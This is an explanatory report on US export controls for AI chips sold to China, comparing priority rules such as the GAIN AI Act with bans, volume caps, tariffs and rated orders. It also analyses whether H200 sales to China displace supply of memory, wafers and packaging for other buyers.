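# Putting American and allied buyers ahead of China in sales of AI chips

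## AI chips and the American rules on exporting them

AI chips are processors built for data centres that train or run AI models. American companies design most of the leading ones, and since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful ones to China. For about three years, officials mostly argued over whether to refuse or allow those sales. A newer kind of policy allows them only after the seller has served other buyers, Americans above all. This is a *priority rule*, a legal requirement that sellers serve one group of buyers before another. Members of Congress proposed one in 2025 in the GAIN AI Act, and the Commerce Department added a version to its chip regulations in January 2026.

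### What goes into an AI chip

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Running the model means using the finished numbers to produce answers. Both consist mainly of multiplying very large grids of numbers, and an AI chip can do thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a handful. Developers of large models connect many thousands of these chips.

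Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market, and AMD is its nearest American competitor. Neither owns a chip factory. Their processors are made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by other firms.

A shortage of any one of three inputs holds up the finished AI chip. The first is processed wafers, which are silicon discs 30 centimetres across that TSMC spends months printing with circuits. Each disc yields only about sixty processors the size of an H200's, and fewer after TSMC discards the defective ones. The second is advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin connecting layer so that data can pass between them along thousands of wires. TSMC does most of this too, on separate equipment. The third is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. SK Hynix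 and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. New capacity for any of the three usually takes more than a year to build, so some buyers have to wait when demand surges.

### How the rules measure a chip

American export rules rank chips mainly by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. If the chip handles several lengths, the highest product counts. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product is the same.

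The table applies that formula to the makers' published speeds. It also shows how fast each chip can read its own memory, because the 2026 rules limit that too.

| Chip | Generation | TPP (approximate) | Memory speed, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Hopper, slowed down for China | 2,370 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | Hopper | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | AMD's rival to the H200 | 20,900 | 6,000 |
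| Nvidia B200 | Blackwell | 36,000 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Rubin | 140,000 | 22,000 |

The Rubin figure uses the speed Nvidia gives for training. The higher speed Nvidia gives for running models would put the chip's TPP near 200,000. At either speed, a Rubin has at least about nine times the TPP of an H200, which is two generations old.

TPP is a somewhat crude measure. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's TPP but more than four fifths of its memory speed. When generating a model's answer, a chip often spends more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them, so the H20 is much more useful for running models than you would expect from its TPP.

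### Licences, and the two ways of reviewing them

An *export licence* is government permission for a particular export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Each type of controlled good has a classification number (the main one for AI chips is 3A090), and the number and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. To get one, the exporter files an application naming the goods, quantity, buyer and intended use. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, then approves the application, with or without conditions, or refuses it.

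The rules also apply outside the United States. They cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, including the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. They cover *reexports*, when a chip moves from one foreign country to another, and *in-country transfers*, when a chip changes hands within a foreign country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes in advance how it will review license applications for each class of goods and destinations. Under a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse by default, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Under *case-by-case review*, they weigh the buyer, the use and the safeguards without a default answer. BIS can approve a sale under the first policy and refuse one under the second, but companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*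 (2026) moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. The 2018 Act let BIS make the change without first asking for public comment, which helps to explain how fast chip rules can change.

### Country groups

The export regulations sort countries into lettered groups. Group A contains various kinds of partners, and group D contains countries that raise specific concerns, each with its own number: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. A country can belong to several groups at once, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move it between them. In July 2026, BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, whose members can receive more goods under standing exceptions, without a licence application.

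Country Group D:5 matters most for AI chips. It includes China, and American export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately each time.

Since 17 November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips are going to Europe. Exporters were evidently unsure whether this requirement still applied after the government stopped enforcing a later rule that had absorbed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did.

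Countries outside the D groups can also face licence requirements. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

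### Sales to China from 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. They covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure of processing speed later called total processing performance (TPP) and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed but had slower links. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test and set thresholds for TPP and for TPP per unit of chip area. Nvidia then produced the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is just under one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

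The H20 stayed on sale until April 2025, when the Trump administration halted sales by requiring a licence. Three months later, the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. The agreement had a weak legal basis because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

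On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25% in return. The offer did not include Blackwell and Rubin chips.

This time the government collected the money through a tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation on 14 January 2026. A tariff is a tax on imports, but it can be used to charge for these exports because the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. BIS's rule, which took effect the next day, offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States; a shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. An H200 bound for China therefore goes from TSMC's factory to the United States, where it incurs the 25% tariff. An American laboratory then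 tests a sample of each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications before the shipment goes on to China. Chips that stay in the country for American data centres are exempt from the tariff.

### What companies may sell to China in December 2026

The January rule still applied on 9 December 2026. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the stronger of the two chips that BIS names as examples, falls just under those limits, while every Blackwell data-centre chip falls outside them. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that American customers will not go short, and its shipments to China must not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. BIS also describes the eligible chips as ones already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, a description that does not fit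 the H20 well because it was made for China.

A presumption of denial still applies to stronger chips, to sales of the H200 to other D:5 countries, and to sales to Chinese companies' sites abroad. A Chinese firm therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Frankfurt.

Officials have used the new discretion freely. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals cover 21 applications and run only to 11 May 2026, a date given in Anadolu Ajansı's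 *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı*. BIS approved all 150,000 chips requested for Tencent but only 75,000 of the almost 949,000 requested for Alibaba.

Deliveries have fallen far short of those numbers, mainly because Beijing has restricted imports. On 14 July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, after China began to grant import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each buyer's American-approved allowance still had to stay outside the mainland. By November around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports,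 and several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For American purposes, the chips in Hong Kong have already reached China.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Those chips had brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.1% of Nvidia's revenue according to the calculation in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國* (黃, 2026). If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong stock, each would have sold for $4,000, far below the price of an H200, so most of that stock probably does not appear in the quarter's sales.

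Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad, and the rule of 19 November 2026 restricts that too. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies companies from D:5 countries or Macau with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Centres that were already above this threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

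Congress may soon change the export rules again. One text of the House's annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the defence bill now includes three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, among them the AI OVERWATCH Act. Its only source is a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

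## What it means to rank markets, and how that differs from a ban, a cap or a tax

A priority rule sets the order in which a seller serves groups of buyers. The seller may sell a lower group only what remains after every higher group has received what it ordered at the going price. The rule doesn't set how much the last group gets, which could be its whole order or nothing.

Suppose a firm can make 100 AI chips in a quarter. American buyers want 70, buyers in allied countries want 20 and Chinese buyers want 40, so the firm is 30 chips short. If no rule applies, the firm decides whose orders to leave unfilled. It could fill the Chinese and allied orders in full and leave Americans with 40.

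If the firm serves Americans first, allies next and China last, it sells 70 chips to Americans, 20 to allies and the remaining 10 to China. The last group gets whatever chips, if any, are left after the higher-ranked groups have bought all they want, up to the number it ordered.

If only Americans have priority, the firm must serve them first but may divide the remaining 30 chips between allies and China as it likes. It could sell 20 to allies and 10 to China, as under the full ranking, or sell all 30 to China and none to allies.

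These numbers depend on the price, because buyers want fewer chips when chips cost more. A priority rule affects sales only when the price is low enough that buyers want more chips than the firm can supply. If the firm raised its price until Americans wanted 55, allies 15 and China 30, it would sell all 100 with nobody waiting, and the rule would have no effect.

A priority rule therefore has to settle what American buyers must pay to keep their priority. The GAIN AI Act, the 2025 proposal to put American buyers first, passed the Senate but was dropped from the final defence bill, according to Lawfare. Under its September text, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), Americans could claim chips bound for China only on the terms offered to the Chinese buyer, including the price. The seller also could not give foreign buyers better prices or terms than it gave Americans.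 Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) calls the proposal a "price control", which overstates it because the seller could still charge any price as long as it gave foreigners no special discount.

### Other ways to limit sales to China

Under a ban on sales to China, the firm sells 90 chips, 70 to Americans and 20 to allies. It has capacity for ten more, which it can leave idle or fill by cutting its price to attract more buyers elsewhere. The full ranking and the ban differ by those ten chips in this example.

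A *volume cap* limits how much a seller may send to a country, either as a fixed number or as a share of its sales elsewhere. If the cap on China is half of sales to Americans, and Americans get the 70 chips they want, the firm may sell China up to 35, which is more than it has left. But the cap does not require the firm to fill American orders. It could sell 67 chips to Americans, 33 to China and none to allies. That would leave the Americans three chips short, which a priority rule would forbid.

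Ranking buyers is different from setting a quota, though critics sometimes confuse the two. The GAIN AI Act doesn't fix the number of chips a firm must sell to Americans before it can export. That number depends on orders, so if Americans ordered five chips, the firm would have to supply five before it could export the rest. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* nevertheless describes the bill as requiring chip makers to meet "a domestic quota" before they export.

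A tax works by raising the price. Suppose the firm charges $20,000 for a chip and the government adds 25% on chips bound for China. A Chinese buyer then pays $25,000, and the firm keeps $20,000, the same as it would get from an American buyer. Some Chinese buyers may drop out at that price. If none do, the firm has no financial reason to serve Americans first, and China can still get its 40 chips. If Chinese buyers will pay more than $25,000, the firm earns more by serving them first.

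The firm might instead absorb the tax and hold the Chinese buyer's total at $20,000. It would then keep only $16,000 a chip, so it would rather fill American and allied orders first, and China would get ten chips. This matches the result of the full ranking, but only as long as Chinese buyers refuse to pay more. A tax also gives the government a financial interest in larger sales to China. At $5,000 a chip, the government collects $200,000 if China buys 40 chips and $50,000 if China buys ten.

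The tariff that President Trump imposed in January 2026 works roughly like this. Its performance limits are "similar, but not identical" to those for the easier export licence review, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the President make companies accept federal contracts and fill them before other work. The President must first find, among other things, that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). When that report came out in August 2026, most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September, and a House bill would have extended them for five years.

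Contracts of this kind are called *rated orders*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a seller generally has to accept and fill them regardless of its other orders. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *11.603 Procedures* (2026) sets two grades, with DX orders ahead of DO orders and both ahead of ordinary ones. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extension of priority ratings* (2026) also requires the seller to place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to do the work, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

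Suppose the Pentagon places a rated order for 15 of the 70 American chips. The firm must make those 15 first. It may sell the other 85 to anyone, including 40 to China, and the other American buyers get no priority.

The priority rules proposed or adopted for AI chips also differ in legal force from a rated order, which compels a sale. They only set conditions for an export licence, so a firm that gives up selling to China has no duty under them to sell to Americans.

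### What happens when American demand changes

The table shows the most chips that China could get under each policy. American demand varies, while allies always want 20 chips and China always wants 40.

| Policy | Americans want 70 | Americans want 120 | Americans want 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ban on China | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full ranking | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Priority for Americans only | 30 | 0 | 40 |
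| Cap at half of American sales | 33 | 33 | 10 |
| 25% tax, if Chinese buyers pay it | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Rated order for 15 chips | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When Americans want 120 chips, they can take all 100 that the firm makes, so China gets none under either kind of priority rule, just as under a ban. The full ranking also shuts out allies, who could still compete for the 100 chips if the rule were only a ban on China. When Americans want only 20 chips, all buyers together want 80, so the firm can serve everyone and a priority rule changes nothing.

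The cap does the opposite. It lets China buy 33 chips while American buyers are waiting for more, but only ten when the firm has chips to spare, because the cap falls when American sales fall.

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) caps sales to China at half of American shipments and adds a priority test, under which those sales must not delay American orders. The office of Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, says the rule incorporated the bill's "core principles" (Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026)), but the bill did not include the cap. In the example, the cap and the priority test together would allow China at most 30 chips when Americans want 70, none when they want 120, and 10 when they want 20.

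The cap is looser than that, because BIS counts shipments from the day the chip first went on sale in the United States. If Americans had bought 200 of these chips in earlier quarters and 20 in this one, China could receive 110 in total, including any already shipped there. An older chip can therefore have a large unused allowance even after Americans have mostly stopped buying it.

A priority rule permits every sale once the shortage ends, so it is an unreliable way to keep chips from China for security reasons. Some proposals pair it with a ban on the strongest chips. The September 2025 text of the GAIN AI Act declared a policy of refusing licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and restricting weaker ones only "so long as" Americans were waiting for them. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban exports of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to foreign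 adversaries. For other advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports will not reduce availability for American customers, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

### Whose orders count, for which chips and over what period

The wording of a priority rule can make it strict or lenient, even in the same shortage. Suppose 25 of the 70 chips ordered by American companies are for data centres they run abroad. BIS counts only orders from customers in the United States for use in the United States, so only 45 of those chips would have priority, and the firm could still fill China's order of 40. The November 2025 version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would give priority to "United States persons" without requiring them to install the chips at home. All 70 would then count, and China could get at most 30.

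Both texts put Americans ahead of China and leave everyone else, including allied buyers, unranked. If Americans wanted 120 chips, the firm could sell them 80 and sell 20 to allies, as long as it sold none to China.

The firm would also choose which Americans to serve first, because the November bill forbids officials to pick among those who request the same chips. A start-up could therefore still wait behind a large cloud company. A start-up that cannot afford the chips would gain even less. The bill defines a *backlog* as orders that the seller cannot fill within normal delivery times, and it counts only documented requests that specify a quantity, a price and a delivery date. American Action Forum argues that high prices, more than a lack of chips, keep start-ups and universities from buying. To the extent that this is right, a priority rule would do little to help them directly, though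 they might find it easier to rent computing power if cloud companies could buy more chips.

The rule must also specify which chips count as the same product. Suppose the firm sells only to American and Chinese buyers, and plans to make 60 new chips and 40 old ones. Americans want 70 new chips, and China wants 40 old ones. If the rule treats the models separately, China gets all 40 old chips because no American wants one, while Americans are ten new chips short. But if both models use the same production lines, the firm could make ten more new chips and ten fewer old ones. A rule that counted the models together would require the firm to do this, and China would get 30 old chips.

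Nvidia said in 2025 that selling the H20 to China had no effect on its ability to supply other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the GAIN AI Act, replied that the chips have the same components and come from the same factories, as reported in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*.

The September text covered backlogs for any "comparable" chip without defining the word. The November version specified chips that share a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply, which supports McGrail's reading wherever chips share production lines. The BIS rule's test for delays is broader, covering American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, but its cap compares only sales of the same chip.

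The result also depends on how far ahead the seller must look. Suppose again that there are no allied buyers, and that Americans want 70 chips this quarter and 120 next quarter. A rule that covers only current orders lets the firm send 30 chips to China now. A rule that also covers next quarter would leave only 10 for China, because the firm would need to hold back the other 20 to fill the American orders it expects. Under the November bill, the exporter would have to certify that it could not "reasonably foresee" the sale causing an American backlog within 12 months.

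Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) objects that officials could easily second-guess such a forecast, since a surge in demand often looks obvious in hindsight. It raises a similar problem with the bill's use of "commercially standard" delivery times to measure a backlog, because a company that estimates its delivery times cautiously could clash with officials who expect faster ones.

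The same yardstick could also make the rule too lenient. The technology analyst Paul Triolo, whom Transformer cites, suggests that waits of several months may be normal for advanced chips. If officials agreed, a buyer who had waited five months might not count as part of a backlog. And if a long shortage stretched ordinary delivery times to a year, a company could treat a year as standard and report no backlog, even with many American buyers waiting.

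## Whether a chip sold to China is a chip denied to another buyer

A priority rule gets more chips to favoured buyers only if the chips that go to China would otherwise have gone to someone else. The senators who filed the September 2025 text of the GAIN AI Act assumed this. Their findings, in the Congressional Record, state that demand for advanced chips "far exceeds the supply" and that Americans wait "many months, if not longer" for the latest ones. They also state that making chips for China and similar countries uses production capacity that would otherwise serve Americans.

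The findings give no figures. They also attribute American waits partly to sales that had almost stopped, since Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July 2025. A better version of the argument is about what would happen if those sales were large. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in Transformer that demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded what TSMC could make since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have left one fewer for customers elsewhere. This is right if supply is short, if Chinese orders don't cause supply to grow, and if the factories could have used the same inputs to make something that other buyers want.

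### How short supply is

In 2025 the evidence was ambiguous. In August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that "everything is sold out". *Nvidia denies H100 and H200 GPU shortage, says supply remains strong* (Ali, 2025) reports that about a week later the company denied having run out of the H100 and H200 and invited customers to get in touch. Nvidia explained that Huang had meant cloud rentals. The two statements can both be true, because a cloud company may have rented out every chip it has installed while Nvidia still has more to sell. Sold-out cloud capacity is therefore evidence of demand for computing power, but not that a lack of chips is keeping customers from getting it.

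At the next earnings call, in November 2025, Nvidia's managers said cloud providers were still at full capacity and named power, financing, memory and chip factories as constraints, according to a summary by VectorShift, an AI software company.

The 2026 evidence is much clearer, because Nvidia now says it can't make enough chips to fill its orders. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, finance chief Colette Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the fiscal year ending in January 2028. She called this "a supply-constrained outlook". Customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100%, and she expected supply to remain the bottleneck at least until the end of that fiscal year. In November the company raised its forecast to 75%, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

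If customers still want 100% growth, the missing 25 points are worth at least $85 billion. That is a quarter of Nvidia's revenue for the first three quarters of its current fiscal year, which comes to about $342 billion including its forecast of $130 billion for the quarter now under way. The full-year figure will be higher. Some of that demand may not be real, since buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. Nvidia also has a reason to tell investors that demand is strong, just as it had a reason to tell Congress in 2025 that no shortage existed. But it has committed money in line with what it tells investors. NVIDIA's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) lists $279 billion of commitments to buy supplies and production capacity, nearly all of it due by January 2029.

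Prices show the shortage of memory more clearly than that of any other input. In August, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said that prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. She warned that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of the fiscal year. Nvidia reported that the margin was still 74.9% in the quarter to October.

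Figures for TSMC are less reliable. Lewis (2026) writes in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* that the company was meeting only a third of the demand for its most advanced manufacturing. That figure is second-hand and presumably counts everything customers would like to order. TSMC doesn't publish its advanced packaging capacity, though it said in 2025 that it was working to double it that year.

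None of this measures how long American buyers wait, and chip makers don't publish their waiting lists, so the senators' claim of "many months" is plausible but unproven. Their claim that demand far exceeds supply was open to dispute when they made it, but by August 2026 it was a fair description of the market.

### How much one chip takes from another

The clearest case of displacement is the sale of a chip that another buyer is waiting for. If an American company has ordered 1,000 H200s and the seller ships them to Shenzhen instead, the American company is 1,000 chips short. This is probably rare for the H200, because most American buyers now order newer chips.

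More often, the Chinese buyer and the American buyer are buying different chips made on the same production lines. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related versions of one manufacturing process, and both use the same generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), HBM3E. TSMC could therefore use much of the capacity behind an H200 order to make Blackwells. A Blackwell data-centre chip contains two processors, each about the size of the H200's single one, so the silicon for a million H200s would make about 500,000 Blackwells.

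The same reasoning counts against Nvidia's 2025 statement that H20 sales had "no impact" on its other products. An H20 contains the same large processor as the H200, with much of it disabled, so each new H20 uses as much of a silicon wafer as an H200. The statement was more defensible for H20s that Nvidia had already made, because selling them used no production capacity. Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge that spring for H20 stock and related purchase commitments after the government halted sales.

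The link between an H200 and a Rubin chip is looser. Rubin uses TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and the next generation of memory, HBM4.

According to a March 2026 Financial Times report relayed in The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output*, two people with knowledge of the matter said Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Rubin. *Nvidia cuts China off from H200*, an article on the investment site Bulios, mentions that Rubin uses a different process and memory but concludes that any wafer not used for an H200 could become a Rubin. That conclusion is too simple, because TSMC can convert some older lines to the 3-nanometre process but needs time to do so, and a finished stack of HBM3E can't be turned into HBM4.

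The H200 and Rubin share packaging and the memory makers' factories. Whether an H200 displaces a Rubin therefore depends on which input runs out first. If Nvidia is short of memory or packaging, making fewer H200s lets it make more Rubins. If it is short of 3-nanometre wafers, making fewer H200s adds no Rubins, at least until TSMC converts a line.

The March report suggests that Nvidia treats the capacity as movable, and so does a later statement by Huang. On 17 March he said that the company was "restarting our manufacturing" of H200s for China because it had received licences for many customers there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). Neither report gives the number of wafers involved.

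Selling a chip already in stock displaces no new production. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of December 2025, against Chinese orders for more than 2 million, according to Reuters reporting in Fintool's *Nvidia Scrambles for TSMC Capacity as Chinese H200 Orders Hit 2 Million* (2025). The roughly 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and the small deliveries to the mainland total less than that stock. Nvidia restarted production, so some of these chips are probably new, but most of those sent to China so far could have been made before the January 2026 rule.

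Selling from stock can still leave fewer chips for other buyers. An American company might have wanted those chips, and if Nvidia restocks afterwards, the new H200s take up production capacity like any others.

### What the memory in a million H200s could equip

Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware, so a million of them hold 141 million gigabytes. The table divides that total by the memory Nvidia lists for each of its newer chips, which gives the number of chips the same amount of memory could supply. The last column compares the total processing performance (TPP) of those chips with that of the million H200s. The B300 is an improved Blackwell with a TPP of about 60,000.

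| Chip | Memory per chip, gigabytes | Chips that 141 million gigabytes could equip | Combined TPP, compared with a million H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 192 | 734,000 | 1.7 times |
| B300 | 288 | 490,000 | 1.9 times |
| Rubin | 288 | 490,000 | 4.3 times |

If memory were the only thing in short supply, selling China a million H200s would leave other buyers with about half a million fewer of Nvidia's current chips. Those buyers would lose more computing speed than China gained.

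These figures are upper limits. The silicon in a million H200s is enough for only about 500,000 Blackwells, so Nvidia would need extra wafers to make 734,000 B200s. With 500,000, the gain in TPP over the H200s shrinks to about 14%. The B300 is a closer match, because the silicon and the memory would run out at nearly the same point. The Rubin figure is the least certain, because Nvidia would have to find 3-nanometre wafers for all 490,000 chips. HBM4 also uses more silicon per gigabyte than HBM3E, so the memory makers could make slightly less of it in the same factory space.

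The freed memory might not go to Nvidia either. AMD, Google and others also design AI chips that need HBM and TSMC's packaging. This makes little difference to American buyers, as many of them use those chips too.

### How many chips are at stake

So far, sales to China have taken up very little of Nvidia's output. In the quarter to July 2026, H200s for Chinese customers brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. In the next quarter they brought in $2.4 billion out of $107.6 billion, or 2.2%. Measured by revenue, that is about two days of production, so if each of those chips had displaced one meant for another buyer, other buyers would have waited about two days longer.

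At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 H200s, which together contain as much memory as about 47,000 Rubins. Amazon's cloud business alone plans to install 2 million more Nvidia chips by mid-2028, according to the August call.

Chinese demand is far larger than this. *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), by the chip-industry analysis firm TechInsights, estimated unrestricted demand at $40 billion to $50 billion. Spread over a year, the upper figure would equal about six weeks of Nvidia's data-centre output at the October quarter's rate. Other customers would easily notice displacement on that scale.

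Beijing has done more than Washington to prevent chip sales to China from reducing the supply for other buyers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites an earlier report that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than a quarter of what American officials had approved by May. As of December 2026, Nvidia's shipments are halted, so these sales take almost no chips from other buyers. That could change quickly if Beijing relaxed its limits and Nvidia started shipping again.

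The chips in Hong Kong are an awkward case for both sides of the argument. The territory lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. While they sit there, neither China nor anyone else gets any use from them. Their memory would have been enough to equip about 290,000 Rubin chips, but it is too late to remove and reuse it.

Some Chinese demand has moved to weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. That is more than fourteen times what the H200 brought in during the October quarter. Cards in the RTX Pro line normally use ordinary graphics memory and don't need advanced packaging, so they take little of the HBM and packaging capacity that AI chips compete for most directly. But they do need TSMC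 wafers, and the three companies that make graphics memory also make HBM. A priority rule that covered only the H200 would miss this overlap in supply.

Extra demand can also hurt other buyers by raising prices. TechInsights argued that Chinese orders would compete "directly with existing customers" and might let Nvidia raise prices by enough to cover the 25% charge. A buyer who gives up because the price has risen has also lost a chip, but doesn't appear in a backlog. In Network World's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China*, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester predicted "minimal disruption" for most companies outside China, mainly because Beijing favoured Chinese chips. Dai has been right at the volumes shipped so far, but his reasoning depends on Beijing's policy and doesn't contradict the TechInsights view of what large orders would do.

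### Whether Americans want the older chips

Most American buyers of new hardware now choose newer chips than the H200. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, brought in only about $2 billion, according to VectorShift, or roughly 4% of data-centre revenue. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock two months later, which also suggests that buyers outside China were not competing for them, unless Nvidia had been holding them back in the hope of a licence to sell them to China.

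Older chips are still in demand. In the same quarter, cloud companies had all their Hopper chips in use, and even those of the generation before. An American start-up that can't get a Blackwell might buy an H200 at the right price. But Chinese buyers want H200s more, because they can't legally import anything better. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

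A rule letting Americans claim H200s at the price a Chinese buyer has agreed to pay would therefore redirect few chips to them. Americans would gain more from a rule requiring Nvidia to use the memory and packaging for those H200s in newer products instead. The objection that nobody in America wants the H200 is a good argument against the first rule but a weak one against the second.

### Whether electricity is the tighter limit

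An American company can't use a chip without a building to put it in and electricity to run it. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that power had become a bigger problem than chips, and that his company could have chips in storage that it could not plug in. If other American buyers are in the same position, a chip withheld from China might sit unused in the United States.

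Nvidia's behaviour shows that sites are scarce. On the company's August call, Huang said that customers now had to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. Nvidia had just reserved a campus in Portsmouth, Ohio, for OpenAI to use. When an analyst asked him to rank constraints including power, memory and chip factories, Huang declined and said that "our entire supply chain is challenged".

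The first phase at Portsmouth is meant to supply 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia says the site could hold about 1.5 million of its chips at a time. That works out at 2.8 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and everything else. At that rate, the 490,000 Rubins from the memory calculation would need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. This is a lot to find at short notice, but it isn't out of proportion to what the industry is building. Nvidia expects the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, which operate in many countries, to grow from about 3 gigawatts to 8 during 2026.

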